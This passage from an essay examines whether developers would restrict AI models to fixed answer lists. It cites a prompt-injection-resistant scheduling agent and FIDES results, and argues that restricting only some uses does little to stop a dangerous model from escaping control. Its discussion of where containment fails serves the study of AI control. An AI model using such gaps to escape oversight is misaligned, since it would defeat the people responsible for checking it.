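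The best reply to the objection is that developers can restrict only some uses. The scheduling agent that Jacob and colleagues tested still writes emails and books meetings, and only the part that reads strangers' messages has to answer from a list. It did its job as well as the unrestricted version, so a company could sell it without offering a less capable product. Where restrictions do reduce performance, the loss may shrink as models get better at reasoning. With policy checks switched off, FIDES completed about 24 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, but only about 6 points fewer when both used o1, which reasons better.

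Whether developers would keep to restricted answers depends largely on who benefits. Customers want protection from prompt injection and may pay for it. A country will admit a foreign AI inspector only if it can't reveal the country's secrets, so the restriction makes that product possible. When the restriction is meant to keep a superintelligence from escaping, everyone benefits but the developer bears the cost. Competition should therefore preserve the first two kinds of restriction and erode the third, unless governments require it of every developer or the developers all agree to it.

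Restricting only some uses of a model is also a much weaker safeguard than Armstrong had in mind. An answer list protects people from a dangerous model only if it applies to everything the model does. If a developer lets a model use tools in one product, confining the same model to yes or no in another does little to prevent an escape.

A developer might accept restricted answers for a model it judged too dangerous to release. Such a model would otherwise earn nothing from the public, so even a few bits of advice from it could be worth selling. The developer would still have to resist using the model more freely inside the company, where outsiders would find it hardest to check.
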